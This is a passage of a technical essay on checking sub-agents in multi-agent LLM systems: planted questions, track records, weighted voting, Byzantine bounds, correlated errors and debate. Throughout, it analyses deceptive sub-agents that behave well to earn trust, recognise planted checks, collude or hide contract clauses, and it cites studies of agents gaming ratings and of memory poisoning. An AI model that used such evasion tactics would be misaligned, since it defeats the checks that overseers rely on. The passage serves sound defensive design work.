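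Planted questions have to look like real ones, including in difficulty, because *How Many Workers to Ask?* found that good crowd workers did much better than poor ones on harder tasks but hardly differed from them on easy ones. Planted questions also have to appear at unpredictable points and stay secret. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify the planted questions if there are only a few in a large batch, and take more care over them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a similar problem when a small pool of questions is reused and workers flag the repeats.

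Sub-agents could do the same if they share a memory file or see the same planted contract twice. The coordinator can also give away a planted question by correcting the answer. The harness has to remove the planted rows before the table is used, or an invented supplier may end up in the company's valuation.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a rule of thumb that the number of planted questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, or about 14 for 200 contracts. That rule is for estimating a worker's general quality, not for working out how many planted questions are needed to catch a rare lie.

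Known answers are also expensive to obtain. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) makes this objection and proposes arranging workers in layers under a supervisor, with objective tasks that a supervisor or another worker can check. Another solution, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) traces to 2011, is to make planted questions by altering material that already has answers. A coordinator could insert a change-of-control clause into a contract the lawyer has already read, and it would know the right answer without paying for another reading.

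### Spot checks and credibility in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing has the same problem with machines. Projects such as SETI@home divide a computation among strangers' computers, and some of those strangers may return false results on purpose. Sarmenta's *Volunteer Computing* (2001) calculates how far planted items with known answers can limit the damage. The system gives a volunteer one of these items with probability q. If the volunteer gets it wrong, the system discards everything that volunteer has returned so far and, where possible, bars the volunteer. At q = 10%, this adds about 11% to the work.

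A saboteur that falsifies a share s of its n items escapes detection with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. If it lies constantly, it gets caught early and all its earlier lies are discarded, but if it lies very rarely, it does little harm. Sarmenta shows that its best plan is to attempt about 1/q lies. The expected number that reach the final result is then at most 1/(qe), where e ≈ 2.718. At q = 10%, that means about ten attempts and, on average, fewer than four successes, however long the job is. Four wrong pixels hardly matter in a large image, but three wrong rows are enough to cause harm in the contract case.

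Sarmenta also proposed a credibility threshold. The system estimates the probability that each result is correct and accepts it only once that estimate is high enough. Until then, it keeps testing the volunteer or gives the same item to others. Let b be the share of saboteurs among all volunteers. After a volunteer has passed k spot checks, its credibility is

1 − (b / (1 − b)) × 1 / (ke)

if the system can permanently bar anyone it catches, and 1 − b/k if it can't. With 20% saboteurs and a threshold of 99.9%, a volunteer needs to pass 92 checks in the first case and 200 in the second before the system accepts its results without a second opinion.

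Credibility thresholds can save a lot of work. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* reports simulations in which 20% of workers were saboteurs and the target was one error per million results. Reaching that target slowed the computation by a factor of about 3 with credibility thresholds, and by an extrapolated factor of more than 32 with majority voting. But the simulated saboteurs lied at random and at a constant rate, unlike a sub-agent that lies only about contracts 47, 112 and 163.

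### Turning past checks into a weight

A track record combines the results of past checks into a score, which the coordinator uses to decide how much weight to give the next contribution. In the system of Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts at a default such as 0.5, and after each question

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

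where η sets the speed of learning, the contribution measures how much the agent influenced the team's answer, and the reward runs from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. With η = 0.2 and a contribution of 0.5, a good answer raises a score of 0.5 to 0.55 and a bad one lowers it to 0.45.

The researchers tested this on teams of two honest agents and three that introduced subtle errors, all running on small models. The scores improved accuracy in most settings even though the honest agents were outnumbered, but a plain majority vote did better on mathematical problems. The results also depended on the judging model that supplied the rewards. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with a much weaker judge, accuracy in their best mathematical setting fell by 54%. If the judge misses an error, the score of the agent that introduced it can even rise, because the formula rewards influence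 on an answer the judge rates highly. A coordinator would therefore do better to base the reward on planted questions and checks against the contracts.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, show how scores can become votes. "Byzantine" faults are ones in which a participant may do anything, including lie. One model proposes an answer, each of the others votes for it or judges its own answer better, and the proposal passes if the votes in favour carry more than two thirds of the total weight. Model j's weight combines a quality score Q_j and a trust score T_j:

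W_j = αA_j + βB_j, where A_j = Q_j / ΣQ, B_j = T_j / ΣT and α + β = 1

Dividing by the totals makes the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with three sub-agents and α = β = 0.5.

| Sub-agent | Q | T | A | B | Weight W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

Suppose sub-agent 1 is a deceiver that earned its scores by answering ordinary questions correctly. If it proposes a false row and one honest sub-agent mistakenly agrees, the row passes with 0.725 of the weight. With equal weights the row would have failed, because two votes out of three are not more than two thirds. The two honest sub-agents also can't pass a correct row without the deceiver, because together they have only 0.55 of the weight.

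In the proposal, fifteen volunteers rated ten models, whose average scores ranged from 77.6 to 88.7 out of 100. After standardisation, the best model's quality weight was 0.206 and the worst model's was 0.027, so an 11-point gap in scores gave the best model nearly eight times as much influence as the worst.

The evidence for the trust half of the formula is weaker. Luo and colleagues drew the trust weights from an assumed statistical distribution rather than learning them from behaviour. Their "consensus security" measures the chance that a vote reaches the two-thirds threshold, not whether the winning answer is true. In proving that the scheme tolerates up to a third of the models being faulty, they also assume that the faulty models have no more than average weight, but a deceiver with a good record would have more.

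### When a good record misleads

Weighting sub-agents by track record assumes that those that were honest before will be honest now. A deceptive sub-agent can exploit this by behaving well until it would gain more from a lie than it would lose from a damaged reputation.

Human sellers do this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site. In the paper's simulated market, GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, only the sellers knew the true quality of their goods, and ratings could take several rounds to appear. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. This is evidence that such behaviour can arise, but the study tested one model in an artificial market with profit as its goal, so it does not measure how often a sub-agent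 reading contracts would do the same.

An agent can also have a clean record because nothing has yet triggered the harm. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested seven strong models on 1,896 cases in which an attacker's content enters an agent's stored state in one interaction and takes effect during a later, unrelated request. The models remained vulnerable even when they did well in single-interaction tests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how a highly rated agent may also pass on bad content from a poorly rated one, so that the coordinator sees only the good rating.

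A coordinator also needs to know which sub-agent a track record belongs to. Sarmenta points out that a saboteur who can open a new email account in minutes can submit one bad result, leave and return as a newcomer, which makes spot checks almost useless. Coordinators make it easy to return as a newcomer because they often launch a new sub-agent for each task. A record can only be attached to what persists, such as the model version, standing instructions, tools and stored memory. If any of these changes, the old score may no longer apply. If the record is attached only to a name on a list, a swapped label, like those in the TrustFork experiments, gives one sub-agent another's reputation.

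The most direct way for a sub-agent to defeat a track record is to recognise the planted questions. If it can spot 90% of them and answers those honestly, passing 92 planted questions counts as only about 9 real checks. In Sarmenta's formula with barring, the chance of a bad result is then about 1%, ten times what the coordinator believes. The coordinator can look for this by comparing the sub-agent's error rate on planted contracts with its error rate on a random sample of real ones. A much lower rate on the planted contracts suggests that the sub-agent recognises them, though with only 14 planted questions the difference could easily be chance.

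### Limiting what a good record can buy

One response is to make trust slow to earn and quick to lose. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent as α/(α + β), where α counts evidence of safe behaviour and β counts evidence of unsafe behaviour. (These are not the α and β in the voting formula.) A failure adds much more to β than a success adds to α, and both increases are larger in critical tasks.

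Suppose an agent starts with α = β = 1 and passes 20 checks. Its score is then 21/22, or 0.95. If a failure counts ten times as much as a success, one failure cuts the score to 21/32, or 0.66, and the agent needs 188 more successes to get back to 0.95. If the same failure happens in a task that counts five times as much, the score falls to 21/72, or 0.29. Li and colleagues suggest isolating an agent whose score is below 0.3 and replacing it with a copy that has a clean memory. That won't help if the fault is in the agent's role description, because the copy has the same description.

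They report blocking more than 86% of attacks in coding tasks, but the hostile agents introduced openly harmful instructions or code, which is easier to recognise than a statement such as "90 days' notice". An agent also loses reputation only after a check has found its lie, which may be too late if it needed to lie only once.

Lei and colleagues tested a different incentive. Sellers could stake money on a claim, and they lost the money if a buyer successfully challenged it. This reduced deception, but a sub-agent has no money to lose, and it is unclear what else a coordinator could make it stake.

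A cap on reputation is more useful here. Sarmenta suggests counting only the last k_max spot checks, so that a long history can't make a volunteer almost unquestionable. With 20% saboteurs, no permanent barring and a limit of 10 checks, credibility never exceeds 98%, so a result that needs 99.9% must have support from another volunteer, however good the first one's record is. Sarmenta also suggests testing more often towards the end of a job, when a saboteur has less to lose by getting caught. In the example with three sub-agents, capping each weight at one third would restore equal votes, and the false row would need the agreement of all three. The deceiver could still block a correct row, but the coordinator would then know to open the contract.

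The coordinator should also check high-stakes items every time, whatever the sub-agent's score. For the purchase, it could have the lawyer read every contract whose loss would stop the factory, and use the track record only to decide how many of the others to sample. A sub-agent with a long clean record might get 10 random checks and a new one 20. If the buyer's own production staff list the critical suppliers, contracts 47, 112 and 163 will be on the list, and the lawyer will read them regardless of the sub-agent's record.

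## Asking several sub-agents the same question

Even if the lawyer reads every contract with a critical supplier, most of the 200 contracts will have been read only by the sub-agent that filled in the table. The coordinator can check an answer by giving the same contract to two more sub-agents and comparing all three answers. Three readings use about three times as many tokens as one, but they still cost far less than a lawyer's review.

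Comparing the sub-agents' answers is of little use unless they work separately. The harness should start each one afresh with the same assignment, block its access to the others' messages, notes and files, and hold back every answer until all have arrived. The question should also be one with a definite answer, such as whether contract 47 ends if the customer changes owners. If two sub-agents say no and one says yes, the coordinator can go with the majority or read the contract itself.

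### How many liars a vote can survive

The fault bound, f, is the largest number of dishonest or faulty sub-agents that a voting scheme can survive. Suppose a trusted coordinator hears from every sub-agent directly, and every honest sub-agent answers correctly. The f liars then lose the vote if at least f + 1 honest sub-agents oppose them, so the coordinator needs

n ≥ 2f + 1

sub-agents in total. That means three sub-agents to survive one liar and five to survive two. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the same rule for building reliable systems out of faulty components. In another set of slides, the computer scientist Lamport applies it to an aeroplane that has three computers and follows the majority. Three motors move the control surface, and any two of them can overpower the third, so even the counting of votes doesn't depend on a single part. In a multi-agent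 system it usually does, because one coordinator counts the answers.

Agents that have to agree among themselves, without a trusted centre, need more honest members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined a commander and lieutenants who communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if

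n ≥ 3f + 1

Slides from Imperial College London show why three generals can't reliably coordinate if one is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because he would receive the same messages either way. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 2 follows his own order to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

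The limits differ because a liar among sub-agents that relay messages can tell each one something different and misreport what others told it. It can do neither when every sub-agent sends one answer to one coordinator. Signatures also solve the problem. Lamport and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge a message, the honest members can agree however many liars there are. A harness that delivers each answer unaltered and correctly labelled serves much the same purpose as a signature, so most coordinators can work with the lower limit. Sub-agents that settle on an answer by relaying messages among themselves need four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

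The higher limit guarantees that honest agents agree, but not that they are right. Lamport and colleagues point out that when generals vote on whether to attack, a few traitors can swing the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. But there is a right answer to whether Contract 47 has a change-of-control clause. If honest sub-agents split on that question, some of them are wrong, and a lying sub-agent's vote can give the wrong answer a majority.

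### When honest sub-agents also make mistakes

Take the earlier example, in which each honest sub-agent gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. With three honest sub-agents, the majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If one of the three is a liar, a single mistake by either honest sub-agent gives the liar a majority:

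1 − 0.9² = 19%

With five sub-agents and one liar, at least two of the four honest ones have to err:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

The same method gives the rest of this table.

| Sub-agents | No liar | One liar | Two liars | Three liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 19.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27.1% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 34.4% |

Three sub-agents, one of them a liar, produce a wrong answer 19.0% of the time, compared with 10% for a single honest sub-agent. The coordinator should still ask more than one, because it doesn't know which ones are honest, and picking one of the three at random would give a wrong answer 40% of the time. In a system with exactly 2f + 1 members, every honest sub-agent has to be right for the system to be right. This becomes less likely as the number of honest sub-agents grows, so the error rate climbs from 19.0% to 27.1% and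 34.4% along the edge of the table.

A coordinator with the contracts on file can catch more false answers by reading the contract whenever sub-agents disagree than by taking a majority vote. With one liar among three, it then accepts a false "no" about contract 47 only if both honest sub-agents make the same mistake, which happens 1% of the time, compared with 19% under a majority vote. The coordinator will also check some contracts when no sub-agent is lying, because three honest sub-agents with 10% error rates disagree on 27% of questions, or about 54 of the 200 contracts. Reading 54 termination sections of 400 tokens each takes roughly 22,000 tokens, which the coordinator can manage.

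Requiring sub-agents to give a location with every "yes" lets the coordinator check the answer itself. If one sub-agent reports that clause 14.3 ends the contract on a sale and two others say no such clause exists, the coordinator can read clause 14.3 to see who is right. It can then find the right answer with only one honest sub-agent, however many others lie, which it could not do by taking a vote.

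### Weighting votes by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-WBFT, a scheme that aims to improve voting by giving confident agents more influence. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of any connected agent that is more confident. The system picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

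The confidence can come from asking the model, or from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. The researchers' tests used seven agents, six of them "Byzantine", and ten questions each from a set of school-level maths problems and a test of safety judgements. When every agent could message every other, the classifier raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14.3% to 100% on both tasks. Asking the models for their confidence was less effective. It raised accuracy from 70% to 90% in maths but only from 25.7% to 30% in safety judgements, and it lowered accuracy in some networks where agents could message only a few others.

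The system survived six bad agents out of seven without breaking the limits of Lamport and colleagues, because those limits allow for agents that lie. The six were honest but weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, and the researchers chose questions that separate strong models from weak ones. The starting figure of 14.3% is one in seven, which is what we would see if the strong model were always right and the six weak ones always wrong. So the experiment shows that confidence can help identify the better model when all the agents report it honestly.

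A lying sub-agent can win by claiming to be certain. Suppose six honest sub-agents say that contract 47 has a change-of-control clause, each with a confidence of 0.9, and a liar says it doesn't, with a confidence of 1.0. All six adopt the liar's answer in the first step. Even if they didn't, the liar would win the second step by 1.0 to 0.9, because that step counts supporters only to break a tie.

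*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes that the receiving agent should judge confidence instead. In its scheme, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives, so a sender's false claims about its own confidence have no effect. The agent discards the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own, up to F of them, where F is the number of bad agents it expects among its neighbours. It then revises its answer using those that remain, and repeats the process for six rounds.

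The comparison of the two schemes used seven agents. In most tests, four ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and one was an adversary that sent a weak model's answers with a confidence of 1.0. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol had four honest agents and three adversaries. The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after the agents exchanged messages, when every agent could message every other.

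| Strong model | Task | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 maths problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 30 common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025, a maths competition | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HMMT-25, a maths competition | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Lee and colleagues designed the attack to exploit the weak point of the rival scheme, CP-WBFT, and they tested only that one kind of lying agent. Still, CP-WBFT performed so badly that a coordinator shouldn't let sub-agents' stated confidence decide a vote.

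In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, SAC did worse than a simple vote would have. The four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so a coordinator that counted the seven first answers would have found a four-to-three majority for the right one every time. Six rounds of exchange lowered the honest agents' accuracy to 93% and used 91 model calls per problem, while a simple vote needs seven. Exchange was more useful to small models. With Qwen3-4B as the strong model, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 68% to 72%.

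Scoring by the receiver also works only if the receiver can tell a good answer from a bad one. A coordinator can check the solution to a maths problem using the problem alone, but to check the statement "contract 47 has no change-of-control clause" it has to open the contract. If it scores the statement without doing so, it is judging only how plausible the statement sounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong.

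### Comparing answers in free text

Software can compare short answers, such as yes and no or 30 days and 90 days, but two honest summaries of contract 47 may not share a single sentence. The simplest remedy is to have every sub-agent fill in the same fields alongside its summary, including the notice period, who can give notice, and every event that ends the contract. The coordinator then compares the fields and uses the summaries only for background.

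General measures of similarity are a poor way to compare sub-agents' answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, scored 15 models' written answers to 737 legal questions against experts' answers. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all the models scores between 0.699 and 0.717, while their scores for factual correctness ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. A wrong answer about contract termination can resemble a right one because both discuss notice, suppliers and breach.

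For a closer look at 350 of the questions, Manrique and colleagues had a model split each expert answer into single ideas, mark the essential ones, and check whether each answer being evaluated covered or contradicted them. A coordinator has no expert answer, but it can list every idea that appears in any of the summaries and check each summary against the list. If only one of three sub-agents mentions that the contract ends on a sale, either that sub-agent invented the clause or the other two left it out, and the coordinator can check the contract to find out which. Asking several sub-agents is particularly useful against omissions, because a sub-agent that hides a clause can't stop another from reporting it.

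Another approach is to have several models score the written answers and combine the scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which "workers" write the answers and "evaluators" give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or fails to address the question. The system combines the five-part scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points and a dishonest one gave it 0. The average was 78.9, but the geometric median led to a score of 88.2.

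Jo and Park also tested collusion by having dishonest evaluators give full marks to one dishonest worker and zero to everyone else. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when there were six colluders, but it chose the dishonest worker's answer when there were seven, still a minority. Some honest answers already ranked below the dishonest one with only three colluders. The test used a single question, and the dishonest answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers.

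Even the honest evaluators were unreliable, giving a wrong answer 83.0 points, which put it in fourth place, and a correct one only 55.6. The median protects the result against a minority of dishonest scores, but it can't correct a mistake that most honest evaluators share. Evaluators that hadn't read the contract would probably give "either party, 90 days' notice" a high score.

### How many votes the answers are worth

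All the percentages in the table of liars are based on the assumption that honest sub-agents make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each additional sub-agent adds less information than an independent one would. The effective number of votes measures this loss.

Let X_i be 1 if sub-agent i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every X_i has the same variance σ², and φ is the correlation between any two of them. The sum of k such variables has k variance terms and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs, so the variance of their average is

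(kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) / k² = (σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of m independent votes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The k answers count as k votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. For values of φ in between, m cannot exceed 1/φ, however many sub-agents the coordinator adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

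9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes

An unlimited number of similar models would be worth about 2.6.

The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that the majority answer would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had been independent, with the same individual accuracy. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, or about 1 in 11. If the models had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong on about 1 question in 5,000.

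The ambiguity of some questions doesn't explain the whole effect, though it may have given a model a defensible reason to differ from most of the annotators. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

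The formula compares variances, so 2.2 can't simply replace the number of voters in the majority calculation. A simple model shows what correlation does to the contract check. Suppose that in 39.1% of cases the sub-agents are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently, which gives a correlation of 0.391. If each is wrong 10% of the time, two honest sub-agents both miss the clause in

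0.391 × 10% + 0.609 × 1% ≈ 4.5%

of cases. The coordinator that opens a contract whenever three sub-agents disagree would therefore miss a liar's false answer 4.5% of the time and not 1%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared company, design and size. Better sub-agents therefore make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes they do make.

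Manrique and colleagues found that when models got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843 on the 305 questions, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. The models had to answer from memory, and a few questions depended on documents they had not received or on rulings too recent to be in their training data. Sub-agents that can read the contracts might share fewer mistakes.

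Voting can still be useful when a coordinator doesn't know in advance which model is best. The 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, so the vote did much better than a model picked at random. A coordinator that knows which model is best should probably use that model and spend the rest of its budget on checking the evidence.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate a limit that no number of voters can overcome. They assume that a model's tendency to get a yes-or-no question wrong has one part that all models share and one that is its own. If a share ρ of the variation comes from the shared part, and each model is right with probability α, even the best way of combining infinitely many models is wrong with probability

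Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This ρ describes the underlying tendency and isn't the same as φ, which describes the errors themselves.) With 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%. These are the questions that are misleading enough for most models to get wrong, so adding more models only makes the wrong majority larger.

### When sub-agents agree for the wrong reason

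Honest sub-agents may agree on a false answer because similar training gave them the same blind spot. For example, they may all overlook that "if the Customer becomes a subsidiary of another company" describes a sale. The usual remedy is to use models from different families, but the benefit seems modest. Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between models of the same family and 0.39 between models of different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven models, which together were worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the original nine models were worth. Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models grouped by ability more than by company.

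A mix of families is still useful when the models are about equally good. In the collection of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. TrustFork also suggested that coordinators respond better to a correction from another family. But the coordinator should choose models by how much their errors overlap rather than by their names. It can measure the overlap with planted questions. Kohli's estimates stabilized only after about 200 questions, so the harness would have to collect results over many jobs. A text search or a human reader may add more independence than a fourth model, because neither shares the models' training.

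Sub-agents can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a poisoned source. If the seller's files contain a forged amendment to contract 47, three sub-agents from three model families may all read it correctly and report that the contract has no change-of-control clause. Adding more sub-agents would produce the same answer, because they would all read the same forgery.

The remedy is to check a different source, such as the supplier's signed copy or the letters between the two companies, which should mention any amendment. The coordinator should also check that the two sources are independent, since a copy in the seller's archive and another in its data room may come from the same scan. A sub-agent that reads only the clauses another sub-agent extracted doesn't count as a second source. The execution record can show which files each sub-agent opened, so the coordinator can count how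 many sources the answers rely on.

Colluding sub-agents deliberately agree on a false answer, and two of them can outvote one honest sub-agent. The main remedy is to prevent them from communicating by removing direct messages, shared memory, shared folders and any other way of leaving notes. In the DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, a trick for passing false proofs spread through both messages and a shared library. Sub-agents that can see one another's answers may be able to argue over them, but their answers no longer count as separate votes.

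The harness can also make it harder for colluders to end up on the same contract. Suppose two of ten sub-agents collude and the harness assigns three sub-agents at random to each contract. Of the 120 possible groups of three, eight contain both colluders, so they have a 6.7% chance of controlling the vote on contract 47 and about a 0.03% chance of controlling the votes on all three important contracts. If the harness used a fixed team of three that included both, they would control every vote. The harness shouldn't tell a sub-agent which others have the same contract.

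Sub-agents that can't communicate can still follow a plan made earlier. An attacker who has changed the instructions of two sub-agents can tell both to leave out the same three clauses of a contract. Two copies of one model with the same hidden goal might also arrive at the same lie separately, especially on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. More specific questions make matching lies less likely. If the coordinator asks how much the buyer would have to pay a supplier after a sale, honest sub-agents should find the same amount in the contract, while liars without a common plan will probably invent different amounts. If the liars do have a common plan, the coordinator needs sub-agents whose instructions the attacker could not change.

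### What disagreement and agreement prove

If a question has one right answer and sub-agents disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the coordinator can't tell from the disagreement alone which one, or whether the error was deliberate. Following the majority isn't safe either. In Kohli's main experiment, the majority was right on only 63.1% of the questions on which the models disagreed. The coordinator should read the contract before it decides.

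Agreement between sub-agents proves much less than disagreement does. It makes a slip by one sub-agent unlikely, but they may all share a blind spot, have relied on the same forged document, or be working together to mislead the coordinator. The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the agreement. Matching quotations of clause 14.3 from the buyer's and the supplier's own copies would be hard to explain unless the clause exists. Three sub-agents that answer "no change-of-control clause" based on the seller's files could much more easily all be wrong. If one sub-agent answers "yes" and gives a clause number, the coordinator can settle the question by checking the page, but no number of "no" answers can rule out a clause that every sub-agent missed.

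## Having sub-agents challenge one another

When sub-agents challenge one another, they read each other's contributions, object to what looks wrong and reply to objections. The coordinator or a separate judging model then decides, so one sub-agent with a good objection can prevail over several that are wrong. In a majority vote, each sub-agent answers alone and the coordinator counts the answers. If one sub-agent finds the clause that ends contract 47 on a sale and two others miss it, the vote discards the finding.

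Researchers call this kind of exchange multi-agent debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two uses: models discuss a question to improve their joint answer, or a judge hears competing arguments about something it may be unable to check alone. A coordinator with a million words of contracts is in a similar position to that judge, but most of the experiments below concern joint answers.

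### How a debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out a common procedure. In the starting round, each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In every later round, it receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' last responses, and writes an updated one:

g_i(t) = l_i(q, o_i(t), g_i(t − 1))

Here g_i(t) is agent i's response in round t, l_i is its model, q is the question, and o_i(t) is the set of the other agents' responses from the previous round. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes the majority answer. If a judge decides instead, one agent may have to defend a given answer while another argues against it.

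The sub-agents vote independently in the first round, so researchers can compare these answers with the final ones to see what the discussion added.

### Why a lie should lose

The argument for debate is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. The sub-agent that hid the clause in contract 47 has to explain away clause 14.3, then a schedule that refers to it, then a letter from the supplier that mentions it. Each explanation is a new statement that may conflict with the files, whereas an honest sub-agent only has to cite them.

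The challenger also has the easier task, because one valid objection is enough to show that the row "either party, 90 days' notice" is wrong or incomplete. Challenges are especially useful against omissions. If a challenger points out that the row leaves out clause 14.3, the coordinator has a claim it can check.

The argument depends on the challenger seeing the evidence, because a challenger that reads only the extracted table can't know what the table leaves out. The judge also has to recognise a sound objection, however persuasive the liar is. If two challengers each have an independent 60% chance of finding the clause, at least one finds it 84% of the time. If the judge accepts a correct objection only 70% of the time, the chance of exposing the lie drops to 59%.

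Whether debate helps seems to depend on who can see the evidence. Qian describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate worked better than having the judge answer directly. Without that difference the results were mixed, and extra rounds brought no significant benefit. A coordinator is in a similar position when only its sub-agents have read a contract, but it can also open the contract itself, which may settle the matter sooner than a debate.

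### One liar among three agents

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes debates between one adversary and two honest agents. The adversary had to defend a wrong answer for three rounds, including the starting round, and was reminded each round not to give way. The questions came from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from tests of common misconceptions, medicine and law.

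The researchers measured two changes between the first round and the last:

ΔAcc = final accuracy of the majority vote − initial accuracy

ΔAgr = final agreement with the adversary − initial agreement

Agreement is the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. The adversary votes for the wrong answer in the first round too, so ΔAcc measures the harm done by the discussion, not by the adversary's own vote. A fall in accuracy with a rise in agreement suggests the adversary persuaded the others. The table gives both changes in percentage points for two of the four tests.

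| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | Agreement, MMLU | Accuracy, law | Agreement, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −10.0 | +8.8 | −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | +27.5 | −22.2 | +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | +39.1 | −14.4 | +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | +20.0 | −9.4 | +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | +9.8 | −10.6 | +23.3 |

On all four tests, the honest agents moved towards the adversary's answer with every model except GPT-4o, where they moved away from it. Adding agents or rounds did little to protect the group.

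All of these models are now old, and GPT-4o's result suggests that stronger models may resist better. The adversary was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the answer it had to defend. A deceptive sub-agent can choose a deception that is easy to defend, such as a row that misleads even though every word in it is true.

### When the better speaker wins

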